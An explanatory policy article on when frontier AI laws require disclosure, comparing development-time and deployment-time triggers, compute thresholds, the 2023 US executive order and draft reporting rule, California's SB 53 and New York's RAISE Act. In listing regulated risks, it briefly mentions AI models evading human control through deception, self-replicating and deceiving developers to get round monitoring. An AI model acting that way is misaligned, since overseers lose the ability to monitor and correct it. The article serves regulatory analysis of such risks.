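# When frontier AI laws require disclosure: during development or at deployment

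## Disclosure triggers and the life of a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They are expensive to train, and only a few companies train them. Since 2023, several governments have required those companies to report on what they build, but the rules differ on when they must do so. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report on a new model when they release it. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government while they were still planning or training a model.

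A disclosure trigger is the event that makes a report due. A development-time disclosure falls due while a company plans, trains or tests a model, even if the model is never released. A deployment-time disclosure falls due when the company makes the model available to outsiders. The choice between the two matters because companies don't release models the day they finish them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a developer's own staff normally use its best model for weeks or months before any release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it to the public.

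### From plan to release

To prepare to train a new model, a company settles the model's size, assembles the data and reserves the chips, often tens of thousands of them. The next stage is pre-training, one long run in which the model learns general abilities from a very large body of text and other data by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the start of this run as the start of the model's life, and count whatever the developer later does to the model as part of the same life.

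Pre-training produces a raw model. In post-training the company refines it, for example by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. At about this time staff start using the model for real tasks, such as writing the company's code or helping to design the next model, often with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers would get. This is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Next, the company may give access to outside testers and selected partners, and finally it may release the model to the public.

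In practice, a model can be in use before its development ends. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally on 24 February 2026. The company called this an early version, so development was still going on. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners, with no plan at that point for general release. A disclosure rule triggered only by a public launch would not have applied to either use.

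A law can attach its trigger to any of these stages:

| Stage | What exists at that point | Event that could make a report due |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A budget of chips, data and time | Intent to train above a set size |
| Pre-training | A partly trained model | Start of the run, or the moment it passes a set amount of computation |
| Post-training | A model that staff can test | A test result that shows a dangerous capability |
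| Internal deployment | A model at work inside the company | First internal use, or a recurring date |
| Access for testers and partners | A model in a few outside hands | First outside access |
| Public release | A product | The release itself |

Whether a company must disclose can then depend on how the law draws the boundary between neighbouring rows. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore give a model to outside evaluators without triggering the public report, but giving the same model to a partner for the partner's own business would trigger it, even if the public has no access to the model.

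### Disclosure lag

The disclosure lag is the time between a model having a capability and a given recipient learning of it, so it can differ between recipients. For Mythos Preview, the lag was zero for the staff who tested it and at least six weeks for the general public, and it might have been different again for a regulator or a rival company. Nearly all such figures are minimums, because a model can have a capability before anyone thinks to test for it, and companies seldom publish the date on which a test first succeeded.

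The same caution applies to any claim that the lag is shrinking. Delaney and colleagues contrast GPT-4's six months with three weeks of outside safety testing for GPT-5, but the two figures measure different intervals. The three weeks are how long one outside evaluator, METR, had access before the launch, and OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. Delaney and colleagues also give a reason to expect the lag to grow: a company whose model speeds up AI research may hesitate to release it, since a release would help its competitors too.

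Once a model is released, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, whether or not its developer cooperates. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them or what a law requires it to disclose. Even after a release, a company can keep an internal version of the model with broader access and weaker safety filters, without the public knowing what that version can do.

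### Why the laws count computation

A frontier AI law needs a test for which models it covers, and if the law applies during development, that test has to work before the model exists. Most of the laws use training compute, which Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations would need more than half a million of these chips running at that speed for a week.

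The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category of greatest concern, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 2023 executive order and SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes only about twenty months. The higher threshold was forward-looking when the US government set it, since no known model had exceeded it as late as early 2025, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

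A developer can work out the number in advance. The European Commission's guidelines set out two methods. The first starts from the design of the model. For a large language model of the dense kind, which uses all of its parameters on every piece of text,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. If the company in the example plans a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, C comes to about 1.02 × 10^26. The second method starts from the hardware:

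C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The Commission's worked example assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of one half. On those assumptions, 50,000 chips would need about 48 days for the planned run. The run would pass the EU's threshold on the fifth day and California's in the seventh week.

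The company knows these quantities at least roughly before the run begins, because it would not reserve 50,000 chips without planning how to use them. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate training compute before pre-training starts, and accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. In the example, the run uses ten times the compute of the EU's threshold, so an error of that size would not affect whether it exceeds that threshold, but it would leave unclear whether the model will end up above or below 10^26.

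A model's capabilities are harder to foresee than its loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, under which loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. On some tasks, however, ability seems to jump, and on a few it has gone down before recovering. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can then add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Developers do forecast test scores, and the Commission lets them submit such forecasts when they argue that a model should escape the systemic-risk label. But developers can measure capability only once a model exists, and can measure it well only after post-training.

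For this reason Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. A threshold picks out the few models that deserve scrutiny, and tests of the finished model are then used to determine what precautions it needs. Compute suits that role because it is known early and because a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Its cost also keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25.

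The objection to compute thresholds is that compute measures risk only indirectly. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", one step further removed than capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy. As training methods improve, developers can also reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses models it would once have covered. There is also disagreement about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about one per cent to the total, while SB 53 and the EU rules count later training as well. The one-per-cent figure dates from 2024 and is a weak reason to exclude post-training if a developer now uses a lot of compute for reinforcement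 learning. The drawback of including post-training is that a model can then cross a threshold months after pre-training ends.

Compute is still a reasonable early trigger because no other measure is available so soon. But a report at the planning stage can show only how much a company intends to invest in a model. Regulators can learn whether that investment produced the intended capabilities only when there is a model to test, so a law meant to capture that information must require further reports as training goes on.

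### Timing and audience

When a report falls due is one choice, and who receives it is another. A law can demand an early report and keep it inside a government office, or demand a late one and put it on the internet. Crossing the two choices gives four combinations:

| | Confidential (government only) | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** (during planning, training or internal use) | The 2023 executive order; the EU's notice at 10^25 FLOP; SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use | A public register of large training runs, as a hypothetical case |
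| **Late** (at release) | The Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice | SB 53's transparency report |

The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the federal government about "any ongoing or planned activities" to train the models in question, but its reporting clause did not require them to publish this information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that a later order rescinded it on 20 January 2025. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report on their websites no later than the day of deployment. The two rules therefore differ in both timing and audience. If one of them calms or speeds up a race between developers, comparing only these two cannot show which difference was responsible.

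Other entries show that the timing of a disclosure and its audience can vary separately. In Europe, developers send both the early notice and the later Model Report through the same confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so the timing varies but the audience stays the same. In California, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and had developers send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. This changed the audience, but the reports still covered models in internal use.

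The timing of disclosure matters for safety because developers, and the states behind them, want to know who is ahead. If reports come late, a company may hold a large lead for months while its rivals guess at its size, and a rival that overestimates the lead may cut safety work to catch up. An early report may reveal the true position, which could reassure a developer that is well ahead or spur on one that is a few weeks behind. A report that only a regulator sees may do neither, unless it leaks. Economists and AI researchers have built models of races in which rivals trade safety for speed to work out which of these effects is strongest, and it is not obvious in advance whether early or late reporting is safer.

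## The 2023 US executive order: reports during training

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on the largest AI models while companies were still planning or training them. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and gave the Secretary 90 days to start. The reporting duty takes up about a page, in section 4.2, and most of the order deals with other matters, from workers' rights to the screening of synthetic DNA.

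### Who had to report, and on what

Section 4.2(a)(i) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Models with safeguards still met the definition, so a developer that had trained its model to refuse questions about weapons still had to report on it.

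Section 4.2(b) used training compute to decide who had to report on a planned model. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, companies had to report on any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, "was trained" covers only finished models, which fits poorly with a duty to report plans. The Commerce Department's later proposal avoided this problem by applying the duty to the training run itself.

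For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. The estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations used 2024 chip-rental prices. At those prices, a run of 10^23 would cost around $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The general threshold affected far fewer developers. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose.

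Companies owed the government three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

- **Training.** Any ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce such a model, including the physical and digital security that protected the training process.
- **Weights.** Who owned and who held the model's weights (its parameters, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model), and how the company protected them.
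- **Red-team results.** How the model performed in red-teaming, a structured effort to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, often by attacking it, and what the company had done about the findings.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They did not have to run these tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report.

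Section 4.2(a)(ii) also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second to report its existence, location and total computing power. That threshold is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at peak speed. These reports would show which companies could train a very large model, whatever they said about their plans. Section 4.2(a) did not let the Department approve or stop a training run.

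Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute from 1950. The best-known part of the Act, Title I, lets a president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers. Lawfare points out that Biden instead used Title VII, which lets the president obtain reports and records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where he needs them to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Using an existing statute let the administration act within weeks, but it also meant that the reporting duty would last only as long as a president wanted it.

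### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys the defence industry, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. It went to companies that the Bureau had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. The Bureau later described the survey as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

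SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 members in software and information, wanted the Bureau to revise parts of the survey, and its comments give some evidence of what the survey asked (SIIA, 2024). They refer to a set of benchmarks, standard tests with comparable scores, that the survey used to assess general performance. They also refer to questions about evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and suggest that the Bureau asked about pausing development and the role of outside evaluators. The benchmarks matter most for a race, because a government with every developer's scores on the same tests can rank the developers.

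In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to turn the one-off survey into a standing duty, and published the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). The process would have run as follows:

1. **Notice.** On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails the Bureau if it is conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or plans one within six months. A notice due on 15 April has to list everything planned until 15 October.
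2. **Questions.** The Bureau replies with detailed questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and on anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security. The draft sets no deadline for the Bureau to send them.
3. **Answers.** The company has 30 calendar days to respond.
4. **Corrections.** If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit, and the Bureau can repeat this until it is satisfied.
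5. **Clarifications.** If complete answers raise further questions, the company has seven days, with the option of asking for more time.

After filing a notice, a company that had no run or cluster to report in a later quarter had to confirm this by email, and could stop only after seven such confirmations in a row. The rule's introduction and legal text differ slightly on how far ahead a company must look. The introduction counts six months from the end of the quarter, while the legal text counts from the notice, which comes about two weeks later.

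The draft defined training broadly, including both pre-training and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Bureau left the lower threshold for biological models to a separate survey. The reporting duty applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. A Chinese company that trained a model in China therefore did not have to report. Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order would have partly closed that gap by making American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines.

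Everything a company sent was to stay confidential. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence.

### One model under the proposed rule

Suppose the rule had taken effect as drafted at the start of 2025, and a company had decided in December 2024 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The run takes 117 days on 40,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed. The cluster is too small to need its own report. Suppose also that the Bureau takes two weeks to send its questions each time, and the company takes the full 30 days to answer.

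| Date in 2025 | What the company does | What the Department would know |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Files its first notice | The company plans a run above 10^26 |
| 28 February | Answers the first questions | Details of the plan and its security; no test results, because there is no model |
| 1 March | Starts pre-training | Nothing new |
| 15 April | Files its second notice, with 38 per cent of the run complete | Training is under way |
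| 29 May | Answers the second questions | Progress of the run, and results of any tests on the partly trained model |
| 26 June | Finishes pre-training | Nothing new |
| 15 July | Files its third notice | The run above 10^26 has finished |
| 28 August | Answers the third questions | Who holds the weights and how they are protected; red-team results so far |
| 15 October | Files a fourth notice, or confirms that it has no run to report | Depends on whether post-training counts as part of the run |
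| 3 November | Releases the model | What the public learns |

The Department learns of this model six weeks before training starts and more than nine months before the public does. Because the reporting duty covers planned training runs, the developer files reports in January and April, before the run reaches 10^26 operations at the end of April. A rule that applied only after a run crossed that threshold would not have required either report.

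The Department gets months of warning about the company's plan, but it learns what the model can do much later. It receives the first results for the fully pre-trained model on 28 August, nine weeks after pre-training ended, and they cover only what the company has tested by then. If a red team finds a dangerous ability on 1 September, the company next files a notice on 15 October, receives questions on 29 October and answers by 28 November, when the model has been on sale for more than three weeks. The Bureau could get an answer sooner by sending a clarifying question, which the company must answer within seven days, but it would have to suspect something first.

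The company also did not have to report releasing a model. Fine-tuning counted as training, but the rule applied to a run of more than 10^26 operations, and it is unclear from the draft whether a few months of fine-tuning belong to the original run. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, complained that the definitions of "training" and "training run" were unclear, and that companies could not tell what they had to file for a model they had already reported. On a narrow reading, the company in the example could confirm in October that it had no run to report, while it was finishing the tests it would use to decide whether to release the model.

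### Objections and replies

The legal objection was that the Defense Production Act did not authorize the reporting requirement. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* raised the question soon after Biden signed the order, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called for the Bureau to withdraw the rule as an abuse of the Act. Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025) made the case in detail. She concedes that the information clause is broad, but argues that it covers only what the president needs to administer the Act, whose purpose is to keep critical goods available for national defence. Presidents have used the Act to obtain minerals for weapons, for instance, and masks during the pandemic. AI is not in short supply, and in her view Biden was pursuing vaguer aims, such as preventing bias and job losses. She adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which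 judges hesitate to read a broadly worded statute as granting a power of great economic or political importance.

The Bureau answered in the Federal Register by tying each kind of information to defence. It said that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could supply the best models, whether those models were reliable and how well the companies protected them. The government also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use such models against the United States. Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, had already listed the Act among the "particularly promising" legal bases for overseeing frontier AI.

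The Bureau's argument was stronger, at least for the reports. The passages Mehra quotes to show that the order pursued general social aims come from its opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists concern weapons, hacking and loss of control. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and parts of section 4.2 are close to that. Her objection is stronger against an open-ended questionnaire, since the draft let the Bureau ask about matters the order did not list.

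Industry's main complaint was the workload. The Bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, which comes to about 333 hours each. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said its members thought the estimate was too low, because a report would need the engineers who run the hardware, the teams that build and test models, the business staff who forecast demand, and lawyers. Neither the Chamber nor SIIA nor CCIA gave its own estimate of the hours. The Chamber wanted annual filing, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted a report every six months or every year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions.

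The Bureau pointed out that the companies above the threshold were all large and well funded, and that a company with nothing new to report could say so in a short email. Even at ten times the Bureau's estimate, each company would need fewer than two full-time staff, a small expense next to the tens of millions of dollars that a single training run cost. Less frequent filing would also have defeated much of the purpose of reporting. In the example, eight months pass between the start of training and release. With a single filing each January, the Department would learn of the plan but receive nothing on the finished model until after its release.

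A stronger objection concerned security. The filings would put the plans, defences and test results of every leading American developer in one government office, and under the draft, companies would send their notices to an ordinary email address. SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held information and warned against the common practice of emailing an encrypted file and then its password, since an intruder in the inbox would have both. It wanted an isolated system with strict access controls. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the Bureau to exempt the filings from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. SIIA asked the Bureau to clarify whether it would.

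The Bureau replied that the Defense Production Act already made the filings confidential. That would protect them from records requests but not from hackers, and a single theft could have shown a foreign government how far along all the American developers were. The Bureau accepted that the information was "extremely sensitive" and invited suggestions on how to collect and store it, so the draft left this problem unsolved.

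Some supporters of the rule wanted it to go further. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* praised the reporting process as well designed. Chaudhry (2024), in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for fuller quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a register of large collections of chips, and a confidential channel for employees to report to the government. An employee channel would have partly fixed the delay in the example, because staff could have reported a September test result without waiting for October. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, wanted reporting adjusted for open-source models so that the rule would not hold them back.

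### What became of the reports

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The comment period on the draft rule had closed a little over three months earlier. A later order, reproduced by Counsel Stack, required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions that conflicted with the new policy, and to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

The rule seems never to have become final, so its quarterly reporting schedule probably never bound anyone. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. In February 2026, FR Tracker, a private site that follows federal rulemaking, showed no final rule for it. Neither page is conclusive, but a final rule would have had to appear in the Federal Register, and there is no sign of one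 or of a formal withdrawal.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place. According to Lawfare, Congress last extended the Act through September 2026, so reviving the reports on the same basis after that date would require the Act to have been renewed. Trump's executive order of June 2026 instead provides for access to certain models for up to 30 days before a planned release, with no power to license them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

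Companies filed some reports under Biden's order. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* states that by September 2024 the Commerce Department had collected initial survey responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. In July 2024 Holmes (2024), in *AI disclosures*, requested the filings of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other reporting company under the Freedom of Information Act. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, replied, but no company's filing appears to have become public.

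The filings probably covered plans more than finished models. The Bureau wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and no publicly known model had passed it by early 2025. So for most of the time the order was in force, the red-team results the government most wanted may not have existed for any model above the threshold.

Even so, the survey let the federal government put the same questions to every large American developer and compare their plans, computing power and test scores before the models came out, a comparison no company could make. It would have been rough, because companies reported their own figures and, as both SIIA and CCIA noted, could count training compute in different ways. SIIA also warned that benchmarks are imperfect measures and that companies can game them. But rough figures are enough to show when one developer plans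 a training run several times larger than anyone else's.

Developers learned nothing about each other from these reports. Each knew that its competitors had to report if they were planning a large enough run, but it had no right to see the reports or find out whether a competitor had filed one. The public had no access either. The president could have released the information if he found that secrecy harmed the national defence, but there is no sign that Biden did so. A company that wanted to know how far ahead its nearest rival was had to rely on rumour or wait for the rival to release its model.

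## California and New York: public reports at release, confidential reports in between

Eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order, California enacted SB 53, its own reporting law for frontier developers. The law's main report is public and is due only when a developer releases a model. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and set up a working group to study how to govern AI, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). That bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 cites the working group's recommendations and relies mostly on disclosure. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect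 in January 2026.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law doesn't require the company to tell anyone that it has started training. Under the draft federal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security could have learned of the training run months before it began.

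### Public reports at release

A company must publish its public report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Access given mainly for development or testing does not count, so outside evaluators can find dangerous abilities in a model months before the company has to publish anything.

The company must post a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with," deployment. Every frontier developer has to include:

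- its web address and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, and their results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- any other steps it took under its own safety framework

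A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that occurs because the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A developer can include all the required information in a system card, the longer document that companies often publish with a new model.

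Readers can learn little from the required contents about who is ahead in a race. The contents leave out training compute, scores on general benchmarks and the date training ended. They include the release date but not the date the company's own staff began using the model, so a reader can't work out the disclosure lag. A large developer's report does show roughly how the model did on tests of dangerous abilities, but a smaller developer could comply without revealing anything about how capable its model is.

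Developers may also redact these documents to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must also keep the original for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state. A company could use the trade-secret ground to withhold detailed test results that would help its rivals, and anyone challenging the redaction would have to rely on the company's description of what it removed.

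Whether or not it is releasing a model, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This describes, among other things, how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about the results and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Because the framework is about procedures, a company can comply without revealing that it has a new model. But if a company suddenly tightens its rules for models that can automate AI research, for example, rivals might guess that it has such a model or expects to have one soon.

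### Confidential reports between releases

Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal ..." of their frontier models, whether or not they release anything. These summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the Office in writing.

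This duty covers only assessments the company has made, so a company that has made none has nothing to summarise. Biden's order had the same gap. SB 53 partly closes it by requiring the company's framework to describe how it assesses and manages risks from internal use. A large developer that promises assessments in its framework and then skips them faces a penalty, but it writes the framework itself. The summary also doesn't have to name the model, describe its capabilities or include when staff started using it.

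The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The California Legislature did not define "extensively", so each company will in practice decide for itself what the phrase means. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how much computing power they use or what work they give it, and use can be extensive by one measure but not by another. If a thousand employees use a model to draft emails, that is extensive use by number of users, but the risk may be small. A team of five that lets the model edit the company's training code without supervision might create a much larger risk.

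The ambiguity matters because wide internal use is the point before release at which SB 53 calls for a company to review a model's risks. A law could have required disclosure at that point too. SB 53 requires the company to have a process for deciding whether to use a model widely inside the company, but does not require it to tell the state when it makes that decision.

Incidents have much shorter deadlines, and these apply to every frontier developer. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report has to state whether the incident involved internal use. The law counts four kinds of event:

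- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

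The injury condition leaves out some events that matter a great deal in a race. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to the Office. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property.

Those protections give the state another way to learn about an unreleased model. Employees who work on critical safety risks may report to the Attorney General, without retaliation from the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Like the employee channel that the Future of Life Institute wanted in the federal rule, this could be the fastest way for the government to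 learn of a dangerous model in development.

None of this information has to reach the public. Incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of the Freedom of Information Act. The Office must restrict access to internal-use assessments to staff with a specific need to know. It may pass incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention internal-use assessments. Starting in January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, but SB 53 does not require a similar report on internal use.

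### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and she and lawmakers then agreed on an amendment that she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The amendment replaced much of that text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

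The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, uses SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "deploy" and "critical safety incident" almost word for word. It requires the same transparency report at the same moment, permits the same redactions and leaves "extensively" undefined too. The differences are mostly in what the state receives and when:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
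|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Filing needed to develop a model | None | Disclosure statement by large developers |
| Public transparency report | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
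| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for reporting failures | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Of the disclosures in the two laws, New York's disclosure statement is required earliest. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the current text, prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York without a current statement on file. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model changes owner. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

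But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, not its models. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This is the closest either law comes to a public register of large training runs, but it will identify only the companies. Most of them will already be well known, since every company on the list will have revenue above $500 million.

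New York has more control over the internal-use summaries. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Department currently expects each summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. DIGIT may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and those copies stay exempt from public-records requests.

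The amendment also exempts the original filings, but it appears to contain a drafting mistake. The exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The equivalent cross-reference in SB 53 is correct, so the error probably arose when lawmakers rearranged the California text. A court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers intended, but anyone who wanted to see the summaries could argue that it doesn't cover them.

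DIGIT can also write rules, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to require companies to give notice when they begin using a new model internally, without a new statute. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. The Office can adopt regulations that accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions each year. Only lawmakers could change when reports are due.

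Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### Hard cases

Suppose both laws are in force, and on 4 January 2027 a large developer's engineers begin using a new model for most of their work. The company has no plans to sell it. While the model stays inside the company, neither state requires a transparency report, however capable the model is or however long staff use it. If the company assesses the risks in January, its summary for New York is due by 30 April, nearly four months after internal use began. California might receive its summary at about the same time, depending on the company's schedule.

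If the company changes its mind and releases the model on 1 March, the public report comes out 60 days before New York's confidential summary is due. The summaries therefore inform the state before the public only when a company keeps a model unreleased for some time. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, a summary on New York's timetable would have been due on 30 April, more than three weeks later.

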